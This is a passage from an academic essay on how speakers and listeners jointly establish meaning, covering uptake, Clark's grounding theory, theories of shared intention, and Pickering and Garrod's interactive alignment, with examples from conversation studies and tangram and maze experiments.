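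For Kukla, uptake includes how people treat the speaker afterwards, not just whether they understand her. Craven and Potter's contrast between asking and telling shows why this matters. If Celia has only asked the workers to do something, they may decide whether to agree, but if she has told them to do it, they can decide only whether to obey.

The example shows that people can deprive a speaker of authority she is supposed to have, but it is less clear that they can turn her order into a request. We could say instead that Celia gave an order and the workers wrongly treated it as a request. This describes the same injustice and gives her a better complaint, because she can accuse them of disobeying her, which she could not do if she had only made requests. Kukla can answer that an authority nobody recognises is not much of an authority. That may be true of a manager whom everyone ignores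 for years, but it is harder to believe of one giving a single order on her first morning.

### Is an ignored order still an order?

A soldier who hears an order and does nothing has disobeyed it, so somebody must have given it. If an act depended on the recipient's response, people could escape any order by not responding.

Craven and Potter describe a family meal at which a mother asks her daughter Katherine to please move along a little and starts pushing a chair towards her. Katherine protests about where she wants to sit. Her mother tells her not to be horrible and says, "Come on, move back please." Later she says, "Now move your leg round the front", and moves the leg herself. In the cases they studied, when children did not comply, speakers typically claimed more entitlement at each attempt and left the child less room to refuse. Katherine's mother behaves as if her first attempt still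 counted and Katherine had failed to act on it. If Katherine's resistance had cancelled that attempt, her mother would have had no reason to press harder.

The objection works against any view on which a listener has to go along with an act for it to count. It does not apply to Austin's view, since the soldier understood the order. Kukla can also reply that a soldier who defies an order is treating it as an order. But then the soldier's response explains little about why it was an order. The sergeant's rank and words had already obliged the soldier to act, which is why doing nothing counted as disobedience.

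An order that nobody hears is a harder case. If an engine drowns out a sergeant's shout, he may later insist that he gave the order, and the soldiers can reply that they never got one. Both descriptions seem natural, and the soldiers are not to blame under either, so the disagreement is more about the word "order" than about what anyone can be held responsible for.

In *Your Word Against Mine*, McDonald (2021) names the two positions in this debate. On the ratification theory, the speaker determines which act is being attempted and the listener determines only whether it succeeds. On the constitution theory, the listener can determine which act it was, even against the speaker's intention. The ratification theory easily explains the sergeant's case but explains Celia's less well. The constitution theory is meant to explain cases like hers, but in its simplest form it gives listeners too much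 power, because a man who took a woman's refusal as consent would turn it into consent.

In a later paper, *Reimagining Illocutionary Force* (2022), McDonald defends a collaborative theory, in which speaker and listener determine an utterance's force by agreeing on it. This is close to the process conversation analysts describe, in which a speaker accepts or corrects the understanding that a response displays. The theory fits the case of Chad and Debbie, who agreed, but it has trouble accounting for what Celia did, because she and her workers did not agree.

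## When do people treat something as understood?

When a listener neither objects nor asks for clarification, the speaker still has to decide whether to go on. The listener may have understood, misheard without noticing, or stopped paying attention. Herbert Clark and his colleagues developed the theory of grounding to explain how two people come to treat something as understood.

### Knowing something together

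Common ground, in Stalnaker's sense, is what each person takes for granted and assumes that the others do too, so two people can be wrong about what they share. They can also add something to their common ground without stating it. In an example from *Contributing to Discourse*, Ann remarks to Bob that even Connie has read *Ulysses*. She takes for granted that other people have read the novel and that nobody expected Connie to. If Bob had never considered either point, he normally starts to assume both as soon as she speaks. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation.

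Common ground requires more than both people knowing something. Suppose a restaurant that Ann and Bob like has moved to another street, and both have heard. Ann says, "Meet me outside the restaurant." If Bob thinks Ann hasn't heard about the move, he will go to the old address. If he knows she has heard, but thinks she believes he hasn't, he may still go to the old address because he thinks she will expect him there. Philosophers therefore say that people have common knowledge, or mutual knowledge, of something only when they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

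Nobody can check an endless list of conditions one at a time. Lewis's *Convention* (1969) bases them all on a single situation, one that everyone has reason to believe exists and that shows everyone both the fact in question and that the others have the same reason. If Ann and Bob read the notice about the move together, each can see the other reading it, and they can work out as many further steps as they need. Clark and Catherine Marshall used this idea in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981) to explain how people can use expressions like "the restaurant".

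Being together helps less when people need to share an understanding of what somebody meant. Ann may tell Bob face to face, "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "She's sleeping", think Ann is talking about Diane, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband. Sending more messages can't remove all doubt either. The computer scientist David Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, cites a proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may go astray. If Bob confirms that he got Ann's message, he doesn't know whether his confirmation arrived, and any further reply leaves its sender with the same doubt.

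People get on with their conversations anyway, and Clark's explanation is that they settle for less than certainty.

### How Alan asks about the car

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses an exchange from a collection of British conversations that researchers secretly recorded in and around universities. Alan says to Barbara, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car." Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "Yeah", and Barbara answers "No".

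Clark and Brennan say that Alan only uttered his question in the first turn, whereas on the standard view of speech acts he asked it then. They note that "ask" has two senses. If Julia can't hear Ken, he can ask her "Are you coming" and still fail to ask her whether she is coming. Alan has asked Barbara about the car in the second sense only once he and Barbara both believe she has understood him.

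In Clark and Schaefer's terms, Alan and Barbara produce a contribution, which has two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan puts forward an utterance for Barbara to consider. He assumes that if she gives strong enough evidence, he can believe that she understands what he means. In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives evidence that she believes she understands, and assumes that Alan will then also believe that she understands.

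Barbara's first response shows how much of Alan's question she has understood. A listener may fail to notice that anyone spoke, notice without catching the words, catch the words without understanding what the speaker meant, or understand. Clark and Brennan think Barbara understood the first part of the question but heard the end without understanding it, so she repeats only the end. Alan confirms it with "Yeah". The acceptance phase ends when she begins her answer and he doesn't challenge it.

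The participants can therefore tell only afterwards that the question was understood. In another of the British recordings, a man asks "who evaluates the property", and a woman tells him that the building society's surveyor does. He says, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". She replies, "whatever people will pay", and he goes on to his next question. Her first reply seemed to complete the acceptance phase but only began it.

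A speaker and listener try to reach what Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion, the mutual belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone who phones to ask for an address, for instance, wants to write it down. In one such call, the other person gives the address in six pieces, waits for a response after each, and slowly repeats the street number when the caller misses it. People who are gossiping seldom need to be so careful. Two people may also set different standards, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old understands a game long after the boy is satisfied that he does.

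This removes only part of the regress. People can stop at an imperfect understanding, but the criterion still requires them to believe *mutually* that they have reached it. Clark and Schaefer could reply, as Lewis might, that Barbara's "No" is a public event that gives both people the same basis for going on. But it is hard to show that people need mutual belief at all. Traum observes that most of the relevant experiments fit equally well with a one-sided belief, in which each person thinks that the other has understood.

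### What counts as evidence

Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. If Ann says "Connie's leaving", and means that Connie is leaving her job, Bob might respond in any of these ways:

1. Continued attention: he keeps looking at her and shows no sign of confusion.
2. A relevant next contribution: he asks, "Who will replace her?"
3. Acknowledgement: he nods or says "uh huh".
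4. Demonstration: he says, "So she's giving up the job."
5. Display: he repeats, "Connie's leaving."

Traum doubts this order, arguing that a demonstration is usually better evidence of understanding than a display, because someone can repeat words without understanding them. Bob could repeat "Connie's leaving" while thinking that she was leaving her marriage, but he would hardly then say "So she's giving up the job". The second item also seems too low, since Ann learns much more from "Who will replace her?" than from "uh huh". A display is best when the exact words matter, as they do with phone numbers. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. It is probably better to say that different kinds of evidence suit different purposes than to rank them all on one scale.

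### Describing an ice skater

In most conversations nobody can check what the listener understood. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, used a task in which a misunderstanding would leave a card in the wrong place. Two Stanford students sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing figures made from the pieces of a tangram, a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way, and they could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times, with a new order each time.

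On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second it was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and from the fourth trial it was just "the ice skater". Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one by the end. The pairs' error rate was only 2%.

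Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, who found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back. This suggests that directors did not say less simply because they were getting used to the figures. In the transcripts, the matcher also sometimes changed the description. One director mentioned a person who seemed to be carrying something, and a hat that was upside down. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director agreed, and on the next trial he called the figure "the guy pointing to the left". Practice does not explain why he replaced his own description with hers. Brennan and Clark later called such temporary agreements conceptual pacts.

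A statistical argument in the same paper is less convincing. On the first trial, directors used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure, because there were fewer figures left to confuse it with. On the last trial, the drop was only 0.4 words. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that the drop should have stayed the same if directors were giving just enough information to distinguish each figure from those remaining. But directors needed only eight words per figure by the last trial, so they had few left to cut.

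### Sharing the work

Speakers often start with a description they know to be poor, or offer one with a rising intonation, as the director did with the two arms. In one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's examples, someone says "That tree has, uh, uh", the listener supplies "tentworms", and the speaker says "Yeah". These practices depart from an older principle of least effort, under which speakers use the shortest expression that will let the listener identify what they are talking about.

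Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose instead that people try to minimise their *collaborative* effort, which is the work speaker and listener both do from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Searching for the perfect description would keep the listener waiting, so it can be quicker for both if the speaker makes a rough attempt and lets the listener help. Sometimes the speaker can only learn what the listener will find clear by trying something. The principle would also explain why listeners ask "Who?" instead of "Huh?" when they can.

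This fits much of what people do, but it is hard to test because nobody has a measure of the total effort that two people put into a reference. Counting words and turns is a rough substitute that leaves out the effort of thinking up a description or trying to understand one.

### Hearing every word

In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Clark found that people who took part in a conversation understood it better than people who only overheard it. A director told a matcher how to arrange 12 tangram figures, and the pair repeated the task with the same figures. Overhearers who could not speak to either of them tried to arrange the figures from what they heard. They heard every word but did worse than the matchers, which suggests that a listener needs more than the speaker's words and some general knowledge. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) count this among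 the studies that confirmed the predictions of the collaborative theory.

The theory explains the result by the fact that only the matcher can say "Okay" to the director. The director stops describing a figure when the matcher has found it. A puzzled matcher can ask about the part she doesn't understand or suggest her own description. An overhearer who needs one more detail may never get it, because the director has already moved on. The comparison alone does not rule out that overhearers also tried less hard because nobody was relying on them.

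Researchers who study transcripts are overhearers too. Replaying the recording helps, but they cannot ask the speaker for the detail they are missing.

The experiment shows that taking part helps people understand the speaker, but it doesn't show that taking part helps determine what the speaker meant. The overhearer's choice was right if it matched the figure the director was describing, and the director's own set of figures determined which figure that was before anyone replied.

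### On the telephone and by email

Barbara could query the end of Alan's question moments after hearing it. Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium, which they call constraints, that affect how easily people can do this sort of thing. The telephone and email, as they describe them, share none of these features.

| Constraint | Meaning | Telephone | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | They share the same physical surroundings | No | No |
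| Visibility | They can see each other | No | No |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality | Each receives a message at about the time the other produces it | Yes | No |
| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Yes | No |
| Sequentiality | Their turns cannot get out of order | Yes | No |
| Reviewability | They can go back over earlier messages | No | Yes |
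| Revisability | They can revise a message privately before sending it | No | Yes |

These differences change how much time and effort each way of grounding takes. If Alan had emailed his question, Barbara would have had to write back and wait, perhaps answering several other people in the meantime. Because repairs take more time and effort by email, Clark and Brennan expect writers to work harder to get a message right before they send it. People on the telephone can't take that time, since a long silence may suggest that the speaker has dropped out of the conversation or has something awkward to say.

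There is some evidence that people adapt in this way. Clark and Schaefer cite Stenström's analysis of the British recordings, which found that questioners acknowledged an answer before going on 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone. The transcripts leave out gestures, so people who were face to face may have been nodding instead. Traum compares two studies with a larger difference. Over 93% of substantive turns got a response that helped with grounding in spoken conversations about planning train shipments, compared with 41% of communications when partners solved a mystery by typing in a virtual world and using a shared whiteboard. The tasks also differed, so the medium may not explain the whole gap, but it is plausible that people acknowledge less when the information stays on a board in front of them.

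### When does acceptance end?

Traum wanted a model that a computer could use during a conversation, and he found Clark and Schaefer's hard to apply. His first objection is that their model seems to let acceptance go on for ever, because Clark and Schaefer treat each acceptance as a new presentation that also needs accepting. If Bob says "m" to show that he has understood Ann, she would have to accept his "m", he would have to accept her acceptance, and so on.

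Clark and Schaefer foresaw the problem that each acceptance might itself need to be accepted. They say people expect weaker evidence of understanding at each step. In one recording, a speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". Clark and Brennan add that when people carry on to the next thing, or just keep paying attention, they aren't presenting anything separate that needs its own acceptance.

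Traum replies that evidence which keeps getting weaker must eventually reach zero. The model has no way to distinguish a step that needs hardly any evidence from one that needs none. He also points out that people may carry on because they didn't notice the last turn. If Ann would have said the same thing whether or not Bob had said "uh huh", he can't tell from her next sentence whether she heard him. Traum therefore suggests checking whether a turn would have made sense without the one before it. Barbara's "No" would have been baffling if Alan hadn't just asked a question, so it is strong evidence that she thought he had asked one.

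His other main objection is practical. A computer has to decide what to do before it knows whether a presentation is complete. Suppose a person tells it, "Move the boxcar to Corning." If the computer says "ok", the instruction is a complete presentation. If the person adds "and load it with oranges" before the computer has replied, the instruction becomes the first part of a longer presentation. This problem matters less when describing a conversation after it is over. Traum acknowledges in *On Clark and Schaefer’s Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration* that nobody intended the model as a design for computer systems.

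Traum replaces the two phases with a set of grounding acts, each of which a person can perform with a single utterance. Someone can initiate a unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask for a repair, ask for an acknowledgement or cancel it. After each act, the computer uses a table to look up what the unit now needs. Alan's question initiates a unit, which needs an acknowledgement. Barbara asks for a repair with "have a car?", so Alan now needs to provide one. He does so with "Yeah", and the unit needs an acknowledgement again. Barbara's "No" both answers and acknowledges the question, so the computer marks the question as grounded.

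In this model, an acknowledgement does not start a new unit, so it does not itself need to be accepted. This ends the regress only by stipulation, but a computer system can use the rule, and Traum and his colleagues used the model in a system for planning train shipments. "Grounded" is only the computer's current best estimate, and either person can reopen the matter for a while if they discover a misunderstanding.

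Traum acknowledges faults in the model. It treats everything as either grounded or not, although people can be more or less sure that they have understood. Its list of acts also doesn't fit every utterance. When a listener repeats part of what the speaker said, as Barbara did, the repetition may serve as an acknowledgement if it is right and as a request for repair if it is wrong. Researchers are still working on degrees of understanding, which Traum's ESSLLI summer-school course, *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding* (2026), lists among its advanced topics.

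### What grounding theory assumes about meaning

Clark and Schaefer do not appear to make the constitutive claim, although they say that contributions "emerge" as people act together. Their grounding criterion concerns whether the listener has understood "what the contributor meant", so the contributor must have meant something for the listener to understand. They also define a signal as an act by which the speaker means something in Grice's sense. When the man with the question about property said "no, I meant who decides", he was using what they call the contributor's veto. It would be odd to give him a veto if the woman's answer had helped to determine what he meant.

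Alan succeeds in asking Barbara something, and they achieve this together. Austin made a similar point, that I have not warned you unless you take in the warning. Grounding theory needs only one claim about speaker meaning itself, that a response is evidence of whether the listener has understood what the speaker already meant.

The theory also fits well with the accountability claim. In one of the British recordings, a woman says "you've got to get planning consent" and pauses. The man she is talking to adds "before you start", and she says, "before you start on that part, yes". Clark and Schaefer hold that she would have been accountable for the whole statement even if she had not repeated his words, because she accepted them. A defender of the constitutive claim could go further and say that she had no particular ending in mind until he offered one. That is possible, but she narrowed his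 ending to "that part" before accepting it, so she evidently had some idea of what she was saying that his version did not quite capture.

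## Is a conversation something its participants intend together?

When the man added "before you start" to the woman's remark about planning consent, they built one statement together. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) argues that people act together like this whenever they use language, even if only one of them speaks. He calls this joint action, meaning something people do by coordinating with each other, such as waltzing or paddling a canoe.

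Clark's main comparison is with a piano duet. When he plays a Mozart sonata alone, he decides when to start and when to slow down, but in a duet with his friend Michael, they have to make those decisions together. He is doing something different in the duet because he has to fit what he plays to what Michael plays, even though someone who heard only Clark's part through earphones might not notice the difference. In Clark's view, speaking and listening are related in the same way as the two parts of a duet. The parts of a joint action can be quite unlike each other, as when a shop assistant slips a shoe onto a customer's foot while the customer holds it out.

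Clark thinks a speaker cannot mean something unless an addressee joins in. He rejects the idea that conversation works like a telegraph, with one person encoding an idea and the other decoding it, and he objects to theories of speech acts that concentrate on the speaker. In a drugstore, a woman called Stone told him, "I'll be right there." Clark disagrees with the traditional view, as *Using Language* presents it, that she made a promise on her own and he had no real part in it.

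### Four levels

Clark divides what the speaker and the addressee do into four levels. Suppose Alan points at a sidewalk and asks Barbara, "Did you see my dog run by here?"

| Level | Alan | Barbara |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Proposes that she tell him about the dog | Considers the proposal |
| 3 | Means that she is to say whether she saw it | Understands what he means |
| 2 | Presents words and gestures | Identifies them |
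| 1 | Produces sounds and movements | Attends to them |

Each row describes a joint action with two parts. Alan cannot get Barbara to identify his words, for instance, unless she does some identifying.

Sometimes different people mean something, choose the words for it and say them. A bride means her vows, but the church chose the words. A spokeswoman may read out a statement that an aide wrote to express what the Secretary of State means. Listening can also be divided. A court reporter's main job is to identify a witness's words, not to answer them.

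Each level depends on those below it. Barbara can't consider Alan's proposal without understanding him, and she can't understand him without identifying at least some of his words. So success at one level is evidence of success at all the lower ones. If Barbara says that the dog went round the corner, Alan doesn't need to ask whether she heard him.

Alan sees only an answer that looks successful. Zebrach gave Annie a helpful answer about shelters when she had asked about roads, so he was cooperating with a proposal she had not made. A detailed answer would usually reveal this kind of mistake, but a plain "No" might not.

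Clark treats level 3 as defining language use and distinguishes it from agreeing to what the speaker proposes. For example, if Arthur asks Beth in an interview which modern poets she has been reading, she could understand him and still refuse to answer. Clark calls accepting such a proposal "uptake", which is more than Austin generally meant by the word. *Using Language* states, "To mean something, you don't have to achieve uptake".

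### What the speaker is to be taken to mean

At level 3, the speaker and the addressee have to establish what the speaker "is to be taken to mean" (*Using Language*). Clark calls the result a joint construal, which can differ from what the speaker first had in mind.

In *Joint Meaning*, Carassa and Colombetti (2009) use Clark's idea to analyse an invented exchange between Barry and his employee Evelyn. Barry asks, "Are you free tonight?", planning to invite her to dinner. Evelyn says she is and suggests they spend the evening working on their project draft. Barry says, "Oh, well ... yeah", and they arrange to meet back at the office at half past eight.

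Evelyn has treated Barry's question as an indirect proposal to work late, and Barry has gone along with it. Barry may wonder whether she misunderstood him or saw the invitation coming and avoided it. Either way, they have publicly agreed to spend the evening working, and both will treat this as what he proposed.

Carassa and Colombetti point out that Barry's intention when he spoke is a fact about him, which Evelyn cannot renegotiate. So Barry and Evelyn negotiated something other than speaker meaning in Grice's sense. The phrase "is to be taken to mean" allows for this because it describes the question's operative meaning, which is how they agree to treat it.

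Clark's formal definition of speaker's meaning is harder to interpret. One clause describes what the speaker intends, and another has the addressee recognising that intention. Carassa and Colombetti find it unclear whether the addressee must actually recognise it or the speaker need only intend them to. If Clark requires actual recognition, a man who shouts "Bull!" to somebody out of earshot has not meant anything, which is hard to believe. If he requires only the intention, he is much closer to Grice than his talk of duets suggests.

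Some speakers may have no single meaning in mind for the listener to recover. In *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication*, Elder discusses a recorded conversation about whether a couple can afford a larger mortgage. One person says that the man is only a tennis coach. The other starts to say what would follow if he has good bank rates and a steady job, but doesn't finish the sentence. The first person replies, "That's true." The unfinished sentence could end with "he won't have a problem" or "he'll be able to pay the mortgage", and neither person needs to choose between the two endings.

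Elder proposes that "what is said" should be the content that both people accept, and that communication succeeds if the listener's understanding is compatible with the speaker's larger goal. This works well for the mortgage example but less well for Barry, who wanted to have dinner and agreed to do some work. He and Evelyn have a joint construal, but it doesn't serve his purpose in starting the conversation.

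### What does it take to do something together?

Clark describes how people coordinate, but philosophers disagree about what acting together requires. *On normative cognition, and why it matters for cognitive pragmatics* (Carassa and Colombetti, 2012) includes a short exchange between strangers on a train that is useful for comparing the main answers. A asks, "Would you mind if I close the window?" B says, "Not at all." A says, "Thank you," and closes the window.

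Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of the intentions of individuals. In *Shared Intention* (1993), he proposes that you and I intend to do something together when

1. I intend that we do it, and you intend that we do it;
2. each of us intends that we do it because of both these intentions, and through subplans that mesh;
3. all this is common knowledge between us.

Our intentions interlock if each of us wants the other's intention to help bring about our joint action. A gangster who intends that "we" go to New York, but plans to lock me in the trunk of his car, doesn't meet this condition. Our subplans mesh if we could carry out both. They don't mesh if we intend to paint a house together but you plan to paint it all red and I plan to paint it all blue.

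On the train, the shared activity could be deciding about the window. A must intend that they decide it together, partly through B's intention to do so, and B must intend the same, partly through A's intention. Their reasons can differ. For example, A may be cold and B may only want to be polite. Even so, these intentions are a lot to attribute to someone who says "Not at all" without looking up.

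John Searle denies that individual intentions can add up to a collective one, even when everybody knows about them. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), he imagines business school graduates who have learned that they can best help humanity by pursuing their own interests. Each does so and knows that the others are doing the same, but they are not acting together unless they have made a pact. Searle concludes that people who act together have a different kind of intention, a we-intention, of the form "we intend". Each person has it in their own head and does their own part because of it.

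For Searle, A asks as her part of what "we" are doing and B answers as his, and neither needs an intention about the other's intention. But A could have her we-intention even if B said "Not at all" to somebody else on the telephone. Searle therefore needs more than what each of them has in mind to explain how they act together.

Searle later distinguished this kind of cooperation from recognition, a weaker attitude. Carassa and Colombetti (2013), in *Interpersonal responsibilities and communicative intentions*, quote his example of a purchase. The buyer and seller cooperate when one hands over the money and the other takes it, but they only need to recognise the notes as money. Similarly, A and B can recognise the rules of English without cooperating to create them.

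Margaret Gilbert starts from what people owe each other. On her view, people create a joint commitment by openly expressing to each other that they are ready to be committed together, in conditions of common knowledge. None of them can then cancel it alone, and each can complain if another drops out. Carassa and Colombetti use her idea to explain the exchange on the train. When A asks, B gains a right and an obligation to take a position. When B agrees, A gains the right to close the window, and it would be inappropriate for B to ask right afterwards whether he could open it.

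They think A is now obliged to close the window as well. This seems too strong, because if A decided she was warm enough after all, B might be puzzled but would have little to complain about. His obligation to answer her question is more convincing.

Obligations of this kind are a problem for accounts that mention only beliefs and intentions. Clark held in 1996 that two people are committed to a joint purpose when they have identified it, are able and willing to do their parts, and believe that all this is common ground. Carassa and Colombetti argue that on this definition, if Evelyn changes her mind before half past eight, she is no longer willing, so the joint purpose ceases to exist and she need do nothing about it. Yet she would probably contact Barry and give a reason, such as a headache. Carassa and Colombetti credit Clark with recognising in 2006 that joint commitments persist through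 time and limit people's freedom. Bratman answers that such obligations usually come from ordinary moral principles about letting down people who rely on us, not from the shared intention itself.

Carassa and Colombetti distinguish mutual responsibility from joint responsibility. If Ann and Bob agree that she will make dinner and he will do the laundry, their responsibility is mutual, because each owes the other something but they work separately. If Bob asks "Shall we tango?" and Ann says she'd love to, they are jointly responsible for a single activity with two parts. A conversation resembles the tango, because neither person can do their part alone. But people seldom agree to have a conversation before they begin, so on Gilbert's account they must usually show that they are ready to have one by speaking and answering.

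### Quarrels, lies and cross-examinations

The host and the caller who argued about Vietnam did not share a goal, except perhaps to win the argument. A liar and the person being deceived want different things from their conversation, and so do a lawyer and a hostile witness. If conversation is a joint action, it isn't obvious what these people are doing together.

The usual reply separates cooperating to understand each other from cooperating towards the same aims. Bruno Bara makes a similar distinction in his theory of communication, which Carassa and Colombetti discuss. Someone who refuses a request is still cooperating in the conversation, but someone who ignores it is not. In Clark's terms, a person who refuses has done their part at level 3 and declined the proposal at level 4.

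This accounts for most quarrels. An insult fails if its target doesn't understand it, so even people who want to hurt each other need to be understood. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle compares a prizefight with an assault in an alley. The boxers try to injure each other within a contest that both have entered, while the victim in the alley has not joined in anything. Searle likens opponents in court and academics who insult each other at a party to the boxers.

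A critic might say that this reply makes the claim trivial, because any exchange in which people understand each other will count as cooperative. But it does lead us to expect that people who are at odds will still correct misunderstandings. Portia, for example, was trying to get off the phone, but she still told her sister that she was not asking her to come down.

Lies also fit the distinction. A liar wants the victim to understand what he means, and conceals only that he doesn't believe it. The two cooperate in understanding, but the victim wrongly thinks they are also cooperating to exchange information.

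Legal questioning is harder to explain, because a witness may not want the lawyer to understand. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks. Bronston said no. The lawyer asked, "Have you ever?", and he replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but Bronston had also once had a personal account in Switzerland. The lawyer took his answer as a denial of this and moved on. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true, and held that the lawyer should have pressed him.

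Clark counts a lawyer's questioning of a witness as language use, within rules that limit who may say what. But if Bronston meant to mislead, he was relying on the lawyer to assume, wrongly, that he was cooperating in understanding. Bratman would have to say that they shared no intention to reach an understanding, since Bronston's plan depended on the lawyer failing to reach one. Gilbert can say that Bronston had entered a joint commitment and violated it, which would explain why his answer seems like cheating even though it was not perjury. This counts in favour of her account, provided that a witness compelled to answer can enter such a commitment.

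Carassa and Colombetti would drop Bara's distinction. They think there is only one concept of cooperation, and activities differ in how much communication they involve. A string quartet needs little communication while it plays, children's games need more, and a chat consists entirely of it. We can accept this and keep the reply to the objection, as long as we specify what two people are cooperating in. Bronston and the lawyer cooperated in taking turns and identifying each other's words, but in little else.

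### Conversations with young children

Two-year-olds take part in conversations, but they probably do not meet Bratman's conditions, which require intentions about other people's intentions and common knowledge of those intentions. Most children under about four fail the standard tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2005 that young children nevertheless act jointly with others, and that Bratman's conditions are therefore too demanding.

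Bratman replies that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention but may not be necessary. This protects his theory from the objection but leaves what the children are doing unexplained. It also raises the possibility that adults on trains usually manage in the same simpler way. The children are less of a problem for Searle, because a child may be able to think of what "we" are doing without thinking about anyone's intentions.

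Gilbert's account requires children to have some grasp of commitment. Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009) tested for this by having an adult stop in the middle of a game with a child. Three-year-olds were more likely to wait for her to continue, or try to get her to, if the two had agreed to play than if she had just joined in. Two-year-olds made no such distinction. So children seem to talk with people for some time before they treat an agreement to do something together as binding. Adults may make up for this by doing most of the coordinating.

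### Talking without a plan

People have conversations without planning them. Clark can accept this because he distinguishes the results that people anticipate from those that emerge. He imagines two pianists playing a duet that a friend has written so that neither can tell from his own part what it will sound like. When they play it, they discover that it is "Greensleeves". They acted together the first time, but they could intend to play "Greensleeves" only on later occasions.

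People can jointly produce a result that none of them wants. In an example Clark borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, the first person to enter an auditorium sits a third of the way back and everyone else politely sits further back. The front stays empty, although they might all have preferred to fill it. A quarrel can develop similarly from remarks that neither person meant as an attack.

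Participants can still intend the smaller parts of a conversation together. Bangerter and Clark, in *Navigating joint projects with dialogue*, propose that joint activities usually emerge as projects with smaller projects inside them. People use words like "uh-huh" and "yeah" to continue within a project, and "okay" and "all right" to enter or leave one. Their evidence comes from well-defined tasks, where the steps are fairly distinct. It is less certain that people divide up gossip in the same way.

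Bratman can give a similar answer, since he thinks that plans are usually partial and that people fill in the details as they go. But then a shared intention to talk explains very little of what anyone says. When Leslie was leading up to the address she wanted to offer, Mary did not share her plan, although she could understand each remark and respond to it. Their shared intentions may have extended no further than the next turn or two.

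## Does mutual understanding rest on checking or on automatic convergence?

Grounding theory and most accounts of joint action assume that people in conversation keep track of what the other person knows and has understood. In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) argue that people seldom need to. They propose a process called interactive alignment, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes people more likely to use it themselves, and two people who copy each other's language also come to picture the subject in the same way. If they are right, people reach most of their mutual understanding without checking for it, and questions like "Who?" are a backup for when alignment fails.

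### How copying could lead to understanding

On this theory, a conversation succeeds when both people have roughly the same situation model, which is a mental picture of what they are discussing, including who is involved, where and when things happen, and what causes what. The models need not match completely. Two people can disagree about whether Labour or the Conservatives should govern Britain, but they need to have the same parties in mind.

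People rarely align their models by explicitly agreeing on definitions. Pickering and Garrod think that priming aligns them instead. Priming means that encountering something makes it easier to use soon afterwards, and they regard it as automatic and almost effortless.

There is evidence of priming in wording, sentence structure and pronunciation. Levelt and Kelter (1982) found that Dutch speakers tended to answer "What time do you close?" with "Five o'clock" and "At what time do you close?" with "At five o'clock". In an experiment by Branigan and colleagues (2000), two people took turns describing pictures, one of whom worked for the researchers and followed a script. After hearing "the cowboy offering the robber the banana", the other person was more likely to use that structure for the next picture than after hearing "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber". Speakers also pronounce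 an expression less fully when they repeat it, and Bard and colleagues (2000) found that they did so just as much when they had only heard the other person say it.

Copying one feature also encourages people to copy others. Branigan's participants reused a sentence structure more often when they were also reusing the verb. Cleland and Pickering (2003) found that hearing "the goat that's red" made people more likely to say "the sheep that's red" rather than "the red sheep". Hearing "the book that's red" had less effect, so the similarity in meaning between goats and sheep seems to strengthen the effect on grammar.

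Pickering and Garrod infer that matching spreads from one level of language to another, and eventually to the situation model. This last step matters most to their theory, but the picture descriptions do little to support it, because someone can copy "offering the robber the banana" without understanding the other person any better. The maze game provides more relevant evidence.

### Two players in a maze

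Garrod and Anderson (1987) put two players in separate rooms, each with the same maze on a screen, and had them tell each other where they were in the maze. Some pairs saw the maze as a collection of shapes and used expressions like "upside down T shape". Others saw it as a network of paths and counted along and up. The schemes were often unique to one pair, but both players in the pair used the same one, usually without discussing it.

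Garrod and Anderson explained this with a simple rule. Speakers match their words and their way of seeing the maze to the last description they had to interpret. If both players follow the rule, they will settle on a single scheme even if neither thinks about how the other sees the maze.

Players also kept to one meaning for each word. A pair who had used "row" to number the levels of the maze, as in "the fourth row", would switch to another word when they were not counting, as in "the bottom line". Pickering and Garrod compare the players to children, who tend to assume that a new word has a new meaning. But priming does not obviously explain the switch, since a player who has just heard "row" should find it the easiest word to say.

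One pair shows that partners can seem to agree while still meaning different things. A says that he is "two along from the bottom one up". B rephrases this as "one along" and "one up", A says "Uh-huh" and "Yeah", and they move on. But A is counting the boxes in the maze, while B is counting the links between them. Almost thirty utterances later, B again says that A is one along. This time A objects that he is two along, because he is in the second box. He adds that he is also two up, if the first box counts as "being one up". A few turns later B says, "Yeah I see where you are."

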